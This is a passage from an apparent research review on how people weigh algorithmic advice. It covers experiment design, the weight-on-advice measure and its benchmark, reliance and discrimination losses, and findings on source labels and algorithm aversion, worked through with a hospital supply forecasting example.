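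Experimenters can plant large errors in the software's otherwise good forecasts. Every participant then sees the same failure, but a failure in week 3 may reduce trust in the software more than one in week 20. Varying the week at random separates the effect of the error from the effect of its timing. If participants are told the software's accuracy rate, that rate has to include the planted errors.

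Participants can be faulted for misusing advice only if they know how accurate it is. Hullman and colleagues suggest showing them past cases, with each prediction next to its outcome. Accuracy information can also change the effect of other design choices. In a second experiment by Harvey and De Baets, guidance about the accuracy of human and algorithmic forecasts could eliminate the effects of feedback. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, varied the adviser, the type of decision and whether people saw an accuracy rate. Seeing a high but imperfect rate increased reliance on a human adviser more than on an algorithm, especially for reporting decisions, where people were under more pressure to justify their judgment to an evaluator.

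To test whether the label on a source changes how much people rely on its advice, researchers have to keep the numbers the same. Logg and colleagues used averages of earlier participants' answers, which they could truthfully attribute either to people or to an algorithm. The exact wording still matters, because advice from "275 other participants" may sound better than advice from one, so they tried several descriptions.

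Participants who don't see outcomes need another way to judge the software. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) tests whether people judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, and give agreement more weight when they were confident. If so, software that shares a manager's mistakes will seem reliable until the manager sees what the wards used.

Experimenters should leave out private information, such as news of a ward closure, if they want the same benchmark weight in every round. To test whether people can spot exceptions, they should include it in some rounds and record which ones.

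More rounds allow a better estimate of each person's habits, but they also tire participants and cost more to run. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance. The trials had a median of 89 decision-makers and a median of 28 decisions per person.

Students and online workers are easier to recruit in these numbers than hospital managers, and small payments matter more to them. But professionals can behave differently. Logg and colleagues found that experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Managers also can't use much of what they know in an invented hospital, so they may do worse in the experiment than at work.

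### The City Manager Game

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) combined several of these designs in an online game. As part of a university course assignment, 69 people played a city manager forecasting quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. The advice appeared to come from the city's own "enterprise AI", an outside "personal AI" or a human expert, but Liu and Sinchaisri had set all the numbers in advance.

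Liu and Sinchaisri studied what happens when employees check an organisation's advice against a chatbot. Suppose a hospital wants its manager to forecast 100 sets, the manager expects 80, and a chatbot would suggest 120. The manager is as likely as not to ask the chatbot, and gives every available number equal weight. In their model, the hospital's software should show 114, which is 100 plus 20 to cancel the manager's low expectation, minus 6 to offset the chatbot. The manager then settles on 97 without the chatbot and 105 with it. The hospital cannot get exactly 100 in both cases, because it has to set the figure before it knows whether the manager will ask.

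Participants played 4 practice rounds and 32 scored ones, and gave a forecast and a confidence rating both before and after the advice. The first forecast counted for 25% of each round's score and the final forecast for 75%. Each part shrank as that forecast's error grew, down to a minimum of zero.

Scoring the first forecast discourages careless answers. Suppose a participant believes the wards need 80 sets but types 40, because only the final forecast counts and thinking takes effort. After seeing advice of 120, the participant enters 100. The participant's belief has moved halfway to the advice, from 80 to 100, but the entries give a weight on advice of 60/80, or 0.75. Scoring the first forecast gives people a reason to enter 80. It also creates a smaller problem, because cautious people may keep their two forecasts apart so that at least one does well. The experimenter can remove this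 incentive by picking one of the two forecasts at random to count.

In the first eight rounds, the advice appeared automatically. When participants saw a single source, the weight on advice fitted to their pooled forecasts was 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert. Averaging each person's weight instead put the enterprise AI lowest, at 0.38, compared with 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. The first method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast, and people evidently gave the enterprise AI more weight in those rounds. Neither set of weights shows which source people prefer, because everyone saw the sources in the same order and on different tasks. When both AI sources appeared, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the participant's own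 first forecast.

In ten later rounds, participants had to type a code against the clock to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code, and in 30% with a ten-character code and ten seconds to type it. Cutting the time to eight seconds reduced this to 20%, although people still tried in 42% of rounds, compared with 43% before. An experimenter who recorded only whether people saw the advice would have mistaken failed attempts for lack of interest. Over the ten rounds, 20 of the 69 participants never obtained the advice and three always did. The codes got harder as the game went on, so boredom may explain part of the decline.

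The last 12 rounds tested a simple way to offset the personal AI. If the true answer was 100 and the personal AI suggested 120, the enterprise AI suggested 80, so that the average of the two was right. In the three rounds that allow a fair comparison, the average final error was 24.9 with this policy and 30.3 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, as the 95% interval ran from an improvement of 15.4 to a worsening of 4.5. Errors remained because people also used their first forecasts. With the weights from the earlier rounds, someone whose first forecast was 60 would have ended at about 84. A real adviser could not copy the policy exactly, since it requires knowing the true answer.

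### When earlier advice changes later forecasts

After 20 weeks with the software, a manager may notice that it raises its forecasts before public holidays, and start doing the same before seeing its advice. Suppose the manager now first forecasts 110, sees the software's forecast of 120 and submits 112. The weight on advice is 0.2, down from 0.25 in the first week, even though the software has influenced the manager more.

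Wang and Baiocchi recommend measuring four effects to capture such changes. The table illustrates them with invented figures for people deciding each week whether to place an emergency order. In the week under study, the share who decide correctly is 60% among people who have never had advice, 70% among those who get it for the first time, 66% among those who have had it every week, and 55% among those who have just lost it.

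| Effect | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Advice every week, against never | 66 − 60 = +6 |
| Immediate | Advice for the first time, against never | 70 − 60 = +10 |
| Habituation | Advice every week, against advice for the first time | 66 − 70 = −4 |
| Skilling | Advice until last week but none now, against never | 55 − 60 = −5 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Someone who measured only the global effect would see a modest benefit of 6 points and miss that the advice had become less useful with practice and had left people worse at deciding alone.

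Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design to estimate all four. Some people always get advice and some never do. Others gain it at different times, and the rest lose it at different times. A five-week experiment needs ten groups.

A common alternative is to randomize whether each decision comes with advice. But people who get advice half the time form weaker habits than people who always get it. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time, and constant exposure raises people's chance of agreeing with it by 20 percentage points. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, a long experiment of this kind would then understate the algorithm's benefit by 6 percentage points. If wrong advice gradually makes people ignore the algorithm, the experiment would instead overstate it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, similarly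 treat a judge's willingness to follow a risk score as partly a result of the trial's design.

The double wedge removes this bias but spreads people over many groups, which makes the estimates noisier. In simulations with the same 20-point habit, it estimated the average global effect more accurately only with at least about 175 decision-makers, nearly twice the median in the trials reviewed. With a 5-point habit, it needed about 3,700. This may help explain why only 51 of the 274 trials examined repeated exposure.

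Wang and Baiocchi wrote their recommendations for decisions between fixed options, but the same comparisons work for the cost of a numerical forecast. In the judge-advisor task, participants make an unaided first forecast in every round, so researchers can estimate the skilling effect without taking the advice away. They can compare these first forecasts with the forecasts of a group that never sees advice. The estimate will be too low if people put less effort into a first forecast when they know that help is coming.

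### A specification for a hospital supply experiment

The following experiment tests whether people use advice better when errors cost more. It includes both good and poor advice because higher costs could make people either more careful or more obedient, and either change would lead them to give good advice more weight. People who become more careful should also give poor advice less weight.

| Element | Specification |
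|---|---|
| Task | Forecast how many infusion sets the wards will use next week; the store stocks exactly that number |
| Information | Use in the last 12 weeks and the number of operations planned |
| Error cost | €5 or €0.50 for each set too many or too few |
| Advice quality | Errors with a standard deviation of 10 sets or 30 sets |
| Groups | One for each combination of cost and quality, plus one at each cost level that forecasts twice without advice; 110 people in each, assigned at random |
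| Rounds | 4 practice weeks and 24 paid weeks |
| Steps each week | History, first forecast, advice, final forecast, outcome |
| Source | "Simulated forecasting software" in every group with advice |
| Known accuracy | 12 past software forecasts beside the outcomes, and the participant's own average error in practice |
| Payment | Participants lose half a cent per euro of error cost; each week a random draw counts the first forecast (25% chance) or the final one (75%) |
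| Starting sum | €20 at the high cost and €11.40 at the low cost, to keep average pay similar |
| Main results | Weight on advice compared with the benchmark weight, and weekly error cost |

Shortages and surpluses cost the same here, so participants have no reason to add a safety margin and one number per forecast is enough.

The experimenter creates the advice by adding a random error to the true outcome, so the software's errors are unrelated to the participants'. If first forecasts in a pilot have errors with a standard deviation of 20 sets, the benchmark weight is 0.8 for the good advice and about 0.3 for the poor advice. Participants in the high-cost groups who used these weights would earn about €4 more over the session with good advice, and €1.20 more with poor advice, than if they ignored the advice. In the low-cost groups, the gains would be a tenth as large.

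If people's weights vary as much as they did in Logg and colleagues' matchmaking task (standard deviation 0.28), this group size gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a cost effect that differs by 0.15 between good and poor advice, such as a rise of 0.08 with good advice and a fall of 0.07 with poor advice.

Participants have no information that the software lacks, so the experiment cannot show whether higher costs make people better at spotting exceptions. A version for hospital staff could tell participants about a ward closure in six of the 24 weeks and leave the closure out of the software's forecast. The experimenter would then need a separate benchmark weight for those six weeks.

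## Measuring how far people move and how far they should

The weight on advice measures how far a person moved, but researchers can easily misread it. They have to compare it with the benchmark weight to judge whether the person moved far enough.

### The formula and its faults

The weight on advice is

(final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

A store manager who first forecasts 80 infusion sets, sees the software's forecast of 120 and enters 100 gives the advice a weight of (100 − 80) / (120 − 80), or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the manager keeps the first forecast and 1 if the manager enters the software's.

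*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a final forecast close to the advice can reflect a high or low weight on that advice, depending on the person's initial forecast.

The ratio becomes erratic when the first forecast and the advice nearly agree. If the manager forecasts 80 and the software forecasts 82, a small revision to 84 gives a weight of 2, and a revision to 78 gives −1. With advice of 120, the same revisions would give 0.1 and −0.05. If both forecasts are 80, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. In one experiment in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, 0.67% of the weights were undefined and another 2.67% were below 0 or above 1.

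Values outside that range can be meaningful. A manager who moves away from the advice may distrust it, or may have noticed something new in the ward records. A manager who starts at 80, sees 120 and thinks the software is slow to pick up rising demand may enter 130, for a weight of 1.25. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports that such overshooting occurs in about 6% of cases in the literature. Its researchers replaced every value above 1 with 1 because they saw no reason to give advice more than full weight. They also used absolute differences, which hide the direction of a change. A manager who dropped from 80 to 60 after seeing 120 would therefore score 0.5, the same as one who rose to 100.

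The average weight can also be one that nobody used. If five managers ignore the software and five copy it, their average weight is 0.5, although none of them moved halfway. The same can happen with one person's average. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who keeps the first answer 70% of the time and copies the advice 30% of the time, for an average of 0.3. When Soll and Larrick plotted the weights from their advice experiments, they found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1.

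A histogram of the weights shows these habits. Himmelstein (2022) uses a statistical model to estimate separately the chance that a person declines the advice, the chance that they adopt it completely, and where they end up if they do neither. These estimates help to interpret a rise in the average weight from 0.3 to 0.4, which could mean that everyone moved slightly further or that a few people who used to ignore the software started copying it.

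Researchers can also plot each person's revisions against the gap between their first forecast and the advice. The slope is 1 for someone who always copies the advice, 0 for someone who ignores it, and in between for someone who always moves the same fraction of the way. A curve that flattens at large gaps suggests that the person doubts advice far from their own forecast. This method needs many similar rounds per person, so Love and colleagues had 89 people repeatedly estimate the proportions of orange and blue in a display. A simple averaging model described their revisions best overall.

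### Truncation, exclusion and regression

Researchers often truncate the weights, replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. This can make people appear to rely on advice they ignore. Suppose a manager ignores the advice but has second thoughts every week, moving 4 sets towards the software as often as 4 sets away from it. When the gap is 10 sets, the weights are 0.4 and −0.4, which average 0. After truncation they are 0.4 and 0, which average 0.2. For a manager who copies the software but wavers by the same amount, truncation would lower the average from 1 to 0.8.

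Excluding weeks with small gaps removes the most extreme ratios. But in these weeks the manager's forecast was already close to the software's, so the experimenter loses the most data on managers who tend to forecast like the software.

Liu and Sinchaisri checked how much such choices mattered in the City Manager Game. They varied the smallest acceptable gap from just above zero to ten units and calculated the average weights with and without truncation. The average weight on the enterprise AI was always 0.38 or 0.39, and the average weight on the human expert stayed between 0.42 and 0.45. Switching to regression made a much larger difference, raising the weight on the enterprise AI to 0.65.

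The regression finds the single weight *w* that best fits

final forecast − first forecast = *w* · (advice − first forecast) + remainder

by making the squared remainders as small as possible. Each week then counts in proportion to the square of its gap. Suppose a manager starts at 80 in two different weeks. In one week the manager sees 90 and stays at 80, a weight of 0. In the other the manager sees 120 and enters 112, a weight of 0.8. The two weights average 0.4, but the regression gives 0.75, because a gap of 40 counts 16 times as much as a gap of 10.

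The average may be more useful for describing people's typical habits. Regression is a better guide to how much money they lose, because the wrong weight costs little when the forecasts nearly agree and a lot when they are far apart. But regression needs a lot of data, because one careless entry in a week with a large gap can shift the result. With two rounds per person, the 95% interval around Liu and Sinchaisri's estimate of 0.65 ran from 0.42 to 0.79.

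A single number is also a poor summary if the weight people give advice changes with its distance from their own estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes earlier experiments in which people gave less weight to more distant advice. The participants in the City Manager Game seem to have done the opposite with the enterprise AI. Researchers can report the weight at several distances.

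Rebholz (2023) proposes a regression in which the weight on advice is the sum of an overall average, adjustments for each person and each task, and effects of features such as expertise and the adviser's label. The regression can use rounds with small gaps between the first estimate and the advice because it does not divide by the gap. Applied to the data from Logg and colleagues, it showed that lay people gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic, while experts gave similar weight to advice under either label.

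### The benchmark weight

The best weight depends on the errors in both forecasts. Let σₚ be the standard deviation of the person's errors, σₐ the standard deviation of the algorithm's errors, and ρ the correlation between them. Assume that neither forecast is too high or too low on average. With a weight of *w* on the advice, the error in the final forecast is (1 − *w*) times the person's error plus *w* times the algorithm's, and its variance is

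(1 − *w*)² · σₚ² + *w*² · σₐ² + 2 · *w* · (1 − *w*) · ρ · σₚ · σₐ

The variance is lowest where its slope with respect to *w* is zero:

−2 · (1 − *w*) · σₚ² + 2 · *w* · σₐ² + 2 · (1 − 2*w*) · ρ · σₚ · σₐ = 0

Solving for *w* gives the benchmark weight:

*w*\* = (σₚ² − ρ · σₚ · σₐ) / (σₚ² + σₐ² − 2 · ρ · σₚ · σₐ)

Suppose the manager's errors have a standard deviation of 20 sets and the software's have one of 10. If the errors are uncorrelated, the benchmark is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. The manager should move most of the way to the software's forecast but keep some weight on the first one, because the two errors partly cancel. If the correlation is 0.5, the benchmark is (400 − 100) / (500 − 200), or 1, which means the manager's forecast adds nothing useful to the software's.

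Bates and Granger published this method for pairs of forecasts in 1969. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of later research, gives the version for any number of forecasts. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, reach the same result for independent errors. In their example, the person's error variance is three times the adviser's, so the advice should get a weight of 75%.

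Managers and software often use the same past demand data and miss the same flu outbreak, so their errors are likely to be correlated. A strong correlation can push the benchmark above 1. At a correlation of 0.7, it is 260/220, or about 1.2. Suppose both forecasts tend to miss in the same direction, and the manager's misses by twice as much. If the wards will use 100 sets, the manager forecasts 80 and the software 90. The best final forecast is then above 90, farther from the manager's forecast than the software's is. A researcher who truncates every weight at 1 would hide this correct response.

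In practice, nobody knows the standard deviations or the correlation exactly. If the store measures a correlation of 0.5 over 12 weeks, the true value could plausibly be from about −0.1 to 0.8. Even if the store knows both standard deviations, the benchmark could then be from about 0.8 to 1.3. *Forecast combinations* reports large comparisons in which weights calculated without correlations did better than weights calculated with them. If the store ignored the correlation, it would use a weight of 0.8. When the true correlation is 0.5 and each unit of error costs €5, that weight costs only about €2 a week more than the correct weight of 1.

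Estimating the weight also adds error. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the added variance as the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the gap between the forecasts. This is why a simple average often beats weights estimated from past errors. Suppose the manager's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the software's 18, with no correlation. Using the true benchmark weight of 0.55 would cost about €53 a week and a simple average €54, but a weight estimated from 12 weeks of records would cost about €56. The store would need about 90 weeks of records before its estimate beat the average. If the software's standard deviation were 10 instead, 12 weeks would be enough, with the estimated weight costing about €37 a week and the simple average €45.

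### What the wrong weight costs

If errors are unbiased and normally distributed, their average size is 0.80 times their standard deviation. If every set too many or too few costs €5, the expected weekly cost is about €4 times the standard deviation of the final error. The table shows this cost for a manager whose errors have a standard deviation of 20 and for software whose errors have a standard deviation of 10.

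| Weight on advice | Standard deviation, uncorrelated errors | Weekly cost, uncorrelated errors | Weekly cost, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | €80 | €80 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 | €57 | €63 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | €45 | €53 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | €36 | €42 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | €40 | €40 |

The average weights that Bailey and colleagues found, between about 0.3 and 0.5, would waste €9 to €21 a week here if the errors are uncorrelated, compared with €4 for copying the software.

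The variance exceeds its minimum by (*w* − *w*\*)², the squared distance from the benchmark, times the variance of the gap between the two forecasts, which is 500 when the errors are uncorrelated. Weights of 0.6 and 1.0 are equally far from the benchmark, so both cost €40, while a weight of 0.9 costs about €37. A manager who uses 0.9 is overrelying by definition, but the overreliance costs the store about €1 a week.

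Two managers with the same average weight can cost the store different amounts. One who moves halfway every week costs it €45. Another who copies the software in half of the weeks and ignores it in the rest, without knowing when either choice is better, costs it the average of €40 and €80, or €60.

A high weight alone does not prove overreliance. If the software's errors had a standard deviation of 40 sets, the benchmark weight would be 0.2, which would cost the store €71 a week. A weight of 0.5 would cost €89, more than the €80 cost of ignoring the software. That weight is therefore too high for poor software, although it is too low for good software. *Context of advice* criticizes many experimenters for neither calculating a reference value nor reporting enough detail for readers to do so. They often treat equal weighting as correct, although it is correct only when the advice and the person's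 own estimate are equally reliable.

Managers also have to judge how accurate the software is compared with themselves, and Bednarik and Schultze worked out what happens when people get this wrong. Suppose a manager believes the error variance of their own forecasts is 20% below the software's, when it is really four times as high. If they weight the forecasts according to this belief, they give the software's a weight of 0.44 and cost the store €48 a week. Simple averaging would cost €45. Picking whichever forecast seems better would mean always keeping their own, which would cost €80. Bednarik and Schultze found that weighting was better than picking one forecast over a wide range of such mistakes. Simple averaging was better when the two forecasters were about equally good or the difference was hard to detect.

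The calculations change if the forecasts are biased or if shortages and surpluses cost different amounts. If the software is usually 10 sets too high, the manager should subtract 10 before applying the weight. If shortages cost more than surpluses and errors are normally distributed, the manager should use the same weight and then add the appropriate safety margin. *Forecast combinations* describes a result by Elliott and Timmermann that the best weight can depend on these costs when errors are skewed.

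Some researchers compare accuracy instead of weights. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* compares participants' final accuracy with that of a statistical model that optimally combines the first judgment and the advice.

### Why one outcome misleads

Suppose the errors are uncorrelated and the manager uses the benchmark weight of 0.8. The manager first forecasts 80, sees the algorithm's forecast of 120 and enters 112. The wards then use 90. The final forecast costs the store €110, while the first would have cost €50. The weight was still the best one given what the manager knew, although the result can look like overreliance.

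Such weeks are common even with perfect weighting. With standard deviations of 20 and 10, the manager's first forecast is closer than the software's in about 30% of weeks. Moving 80% of the way towards the software makes the forecast worse than the first one in 25% of weeks. A supervisor who thinks the manager should have entered whichever forecast turned out closer would find fault every week, because the manager would have relied on the software too much in 30% of weeks and too little in the other 70%.

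That supervisor's standard is also unattainable. A manager who always entered the closer forecast would cost the store about €30 a week, but a manager with only the two forecasts to go on cannot get below €36 on average. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) draw on Fok and Weld's distinction between "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the advice was correct, and "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on how well each source could be expected to do.

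### Relying too much and relying at the wrong time

A manager can follow the software in about the right share of weeks but choose the wrong weeks. For decisions in which a person must choose between their own answer and the AI's, Guo and colleagues separate mistakes in how often people follow the AI from mistakes in when they follow it. They define the *reliance level* as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two differ.

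Suppose the store manager has to submit either their own forecast or the software's each week. In 60 of 100 weeks, conditions are normal, and the software's forecast costs €30 on average while the manager's costs €70. In the other 40 weeks, a ward is closed. The manager knows this, but the software's forecast doesn't account for it. In those weeks, the software's forecast costs €90 and the manager's costs €50. The manager follows the software in 45 of the normal weeks and 25 of the closure weeks.

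| Policy | Normal weeks following the software | Closure weeks following the software | Average weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the manager's forecast | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | €62 |
| Always use the software's forecast | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | €54 |
| Choose the better forecast for the type of week | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | €38 |
| Follow the software in 70 weeks, chosen as well as possible | 60 of 60 | 10 of 40 | €42 |
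| What the manager does | 45 of 60 | 25 of 40 | €54 |

The *rational baseline* is the cost of the better of the two fixed policies, here €54 a week. The *rational benchmark* is the cost of making the best choice with the available information, here €38 a week. Choosing well can therefore save at most €16 a week. The manager saves none of this, because their choices cost the same as always following the software.

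To explain why, Guo and colleagues consider an ideal decision-maker who also follows the software in 70% of weeks but picks the best weeks to do so. Those decisions cost €42. The €4 above the benchmark is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the software in 70 weeks instead of 60. The remaining €12 is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong weeks. As shares of the possible saving, the two losses are 25% and 75%. Persuading this manager to follow the software less often would recover at most €4 unless the manager also chose the weeks better.

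Guo and colleagues applied this method to earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations of the AI's answers had led people to overrely on it. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but that this did very little harm. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept.

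In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from consulting both rather than the AI alone. Low scores in such an experiment are weak evidence about whether people can combine their knowledge with an AI's. The framework could still show why telling people the AI's accuracy worked better than highlighting words in the review. Reliance losses were similar, but people told the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss.

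Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss than people who saw the AI's prediction from the start. The order of steps in a judge-advisor task can therefore change the kind of mistake people make.

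The rational benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. If each hotel review appears only once, a researcher cannot observe how often the AI is right about reviews exactly like it. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit for the benchmark by assuming the ideal decision-maker knew the recorded outcomes, which reintroduces the problem of hindsight. They calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases and checking the groups on data they had set aside. Their main results use the upper limit, but the lower one led to the same conclusions.

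The framework does not cover final forecasts that fall between the person's and the algorithm's, which Guo and colleagues leave to future work, but a similar calculation is possible with weights. The manager who copies the software in half of the weeks and ignores it in the others costs the store €60, or €24 more than the benchmark weight of 0.8. A steady weight of 0.5, the manager's average, would cost €45. So €9 of the excess comes from an average weight that is too low, and €15 from switching between 0 and 1 for no good reason.

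### Counting correct and incorrect switches

Many researchers use simpler measures. In the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight research teams reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight how often they switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether the AI was right. A common way of counting overreliance includes cases where the person and the AI both start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, even though the advice changed nothing.

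Ten teams used a measure by Schemmer and colleagues that leaves out cases in which the person and the AI were both right or both wrong at first. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Suppose a manager decides each week whether to place an emergency order. In 40 weeks the manager is wrong at first and the software is right, and the manager switches in 24 of them, so relative AI reliance is 0.6. In another 20 weeks the manager is right at first and the software is wrong, and the manager keeps the original decision in 15 of them, so relative self-reliance is 0.75.

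These counts are easy to calculate and show which kind of mistake is more common, but they give every mistake the same weight. Two managers who each wrongly switch to the software in five different weeks get the same score, even if one loses €10 each time and the other €200. The counts also depend on outcomes, so they record a sensible decision to follow good software as a failure whenever the software happens to be wrong.

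Forecasts of quantities add another difficulty, because the researcher has to decide how close a forecast must be to count as correct. If the limit is an error of 10 sets, a miss of 11 is scored the same as a miss of 60.

### What trust questionnaires can add

Researchers often also ask people how much they trust the AI, but trust and reliance can differ, as they did in two studies that Love and colleagues describe. In one, people's estimates of an aid's reliability did not match how much they used it. In the other, people answered comprehension questions with help from a chatbot, and their stated trust differed so much from their behaviour that the researchers called the difference the "trust reliance paradox".

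Asking people about specific beliefs can help explain why they give a forecast the wrong weight. Suppose two managers both give the software a weight of 0.5 when the benchmark is 0.8, and a researcher asks how large each forecaster's errors usually are. One manager says about 20 sets for both. Equal errors would justify a weight of 0.5, so this manager is acting sensibly on a mistaken belief, and a list of the software's past errors might help. The other manager correctly says 20 sets for their own forecasts and 10 for the software's. This manager already knows the software is better but still moves only halfway, so the same list would probably change nothing.

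## How people revise their forecasts after algorithmic advice

Logg and colleagues report that people usually move 30% to 35% of the way from their own forecast towards the advice, which is close to the lower averages that Bailey and colleagues found. At that rate, a manager who first forecasts 80 infusion sets and then sees the software's forecast of 120 would enter about 93. A manager who moved halfway, to 100, would be more receptive to advice than most people. Most studies of these revisions did not vary what an error costs, and some attached no cost to errors.

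### Why people stop a third of the way

Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested that people favor their own judgment because they know only their own reasons. People may also be overconfident and rate their judgment above that of others who are just as good. They may also be attached to their first answer and keep it even while admitting that another is more likely to be right.

Logg and colleagues found some evidence that people are overconfident in their own judgment. They asked 403 people to rank an American state by its number of departing airline passengers, with a bonus of up to $1 for accuracy. Before seeing any facts about the state, participants chose whose ranking would determine the bonus. When the choice was between a statistical model and another participant, 88% chose the model, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Participants also had more confidence in their own ranking than in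 another participant's, although both rankers would see the same facts. On average, they had the most confidence in the model.

Moving only a third of the way toward advice is a bigger mistake when the advice is more accurate. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues gave 671 people advice on a visual estimate. They told some that it came from one person, chosen at random from 314, and others that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. People gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. A single person's estimate should get a weight of about 0.5, because it is as good as the participant's own, and an average of 314 estimates should get almost 1. Participants therefore showed algorithm appreciation, but they fell further short of the right weight with the algorithm than with the person.

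### The same number under different labels

In 2009, Önkal and colleagues gave people identical forecasts of stock prices, attributed either to a human expert or to a statistical method. People revised their own forecasts more when the advice was attributed to the expert. In 2019, Logg and colleagues made similar comparisons on other tasks and found that people revised more when the advice was attributed to an algorithm. The table shows the average weight on advice in four of their experiments.

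| Task | People | Human label | Algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecast a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess the man's weight, with advice from one person or an algorithm | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Researchers in the field did not expect this. Logg and colleagues showed 119 of them the materials from the dating experiment and offered a bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithmic advice.

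The findings may conflict because the studies compared algorithms with different kinds of people. Önkal and colleagues' participants compared a statistical method with an expert, while Logg and colleagues' participants compared an algorithm with ordinary people. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study of 3,600 Americans that used predictions of the S&P 500 share index from human analysts, an AI system or both. These participants also preferred the professionals, although women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to the AI's forecasts.

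Labelling advice as an expert's does not always make people rely on it more, however. For a flood-forecasting experiment in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller gave people the same numbers, labelled as coming from either an "algorithm" or an "expert". On average, people gave the advice a weight of 0.40 when it was labelled as the algorithm's and 0.31 when it was labelled as the expert's.

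The kind of task may also matter. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, cite research by Castelo and colleagues in which people relied on algorithms more for objective tasks than for subjective ones. That could explain why people prefer a friend's film recommendation, but it fits poorly with the dating experiment, where people gave the algorithm more weight on a question of personal taste. It also does not explain the stock price results, since a stock price is as objective as a song's place in the charts.

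People who clearly prefer human advisers may still give algorithmic advice as much weight in their forecasts. Musso and Kappes (2023) asked people which kind of adviser they preferred, then had them play an investment game for money with advice from either an AI or a human. In one experiment, 138 people played 32 rounds, and in the other, 578 people played 26. Musso reports in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* that participants preferred human advice but used both kinds about equally. Himmelstein and Budescu found the same gap between preference and influence in geopolitical forecasts. A hospital therefore cannot assume that managers who say they prefer a colleague's advice will ignore the software.

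### Harder tasks

People take more advice when a task is hard, and the advice's labelled source can then matter slightly more. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (2021), Bogert, Schecter and Watson report three experiments in which about 1,500 people estimated the size of crowds in photographs. The hard pictures showed up to 5,000 people, and each easy picture was an enlarged corner of a hard one. The advice was labelled as coming from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct number.

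In the first experiment, 530 people gave the algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight than the crowd's, and a further 0.04 on hard pictures. In the second, 514 people saw advice from both sources. The algorithm's advantage was too small to distinguish from zero on easy pictures, but it was again 0.04 larger on hard ones. This 0.04 difference was much smaller than the effect of difficulty itself. In the first experiment, people gave advice from either source about 0.15 more weight on hard pictures than on easy ones.

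Moving further toward the advice was correct there because the advice was perfect whatever the crowd's size, but it is not always correct in a difficult week at the hospital store. Suppose a flu outbreak doubles the standard deviation of the manager's errors from 20 sets to 40, and the software's from 10 to 20. If the errors are uncorrelated, the benchmark weight on the software is 0.8 in both normal and flu weeks. The manager should rely more on the software in hard weeks only if its errors grow proportionally less than the manager's.

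Other studies of task difficulty found different results. Logg and colleagues found no link between how hard people thought it was to guess the man's weight and how much advice they took. Bogert and colleagues mention another study in which people relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder. They reasonably consider their own manipulation of difficulty stronger and more precise, but all their evidence comes from counting people in pictures.

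### Seeing an algorithm err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people chose between an algorithm's forecasts and human forecasts, either their own or another participant's. Some had already seen how the forecasters performed. Those who had seen the algorithm err were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate on average than any single participant, and they were more forgiving of human errors than of the algorithm's.

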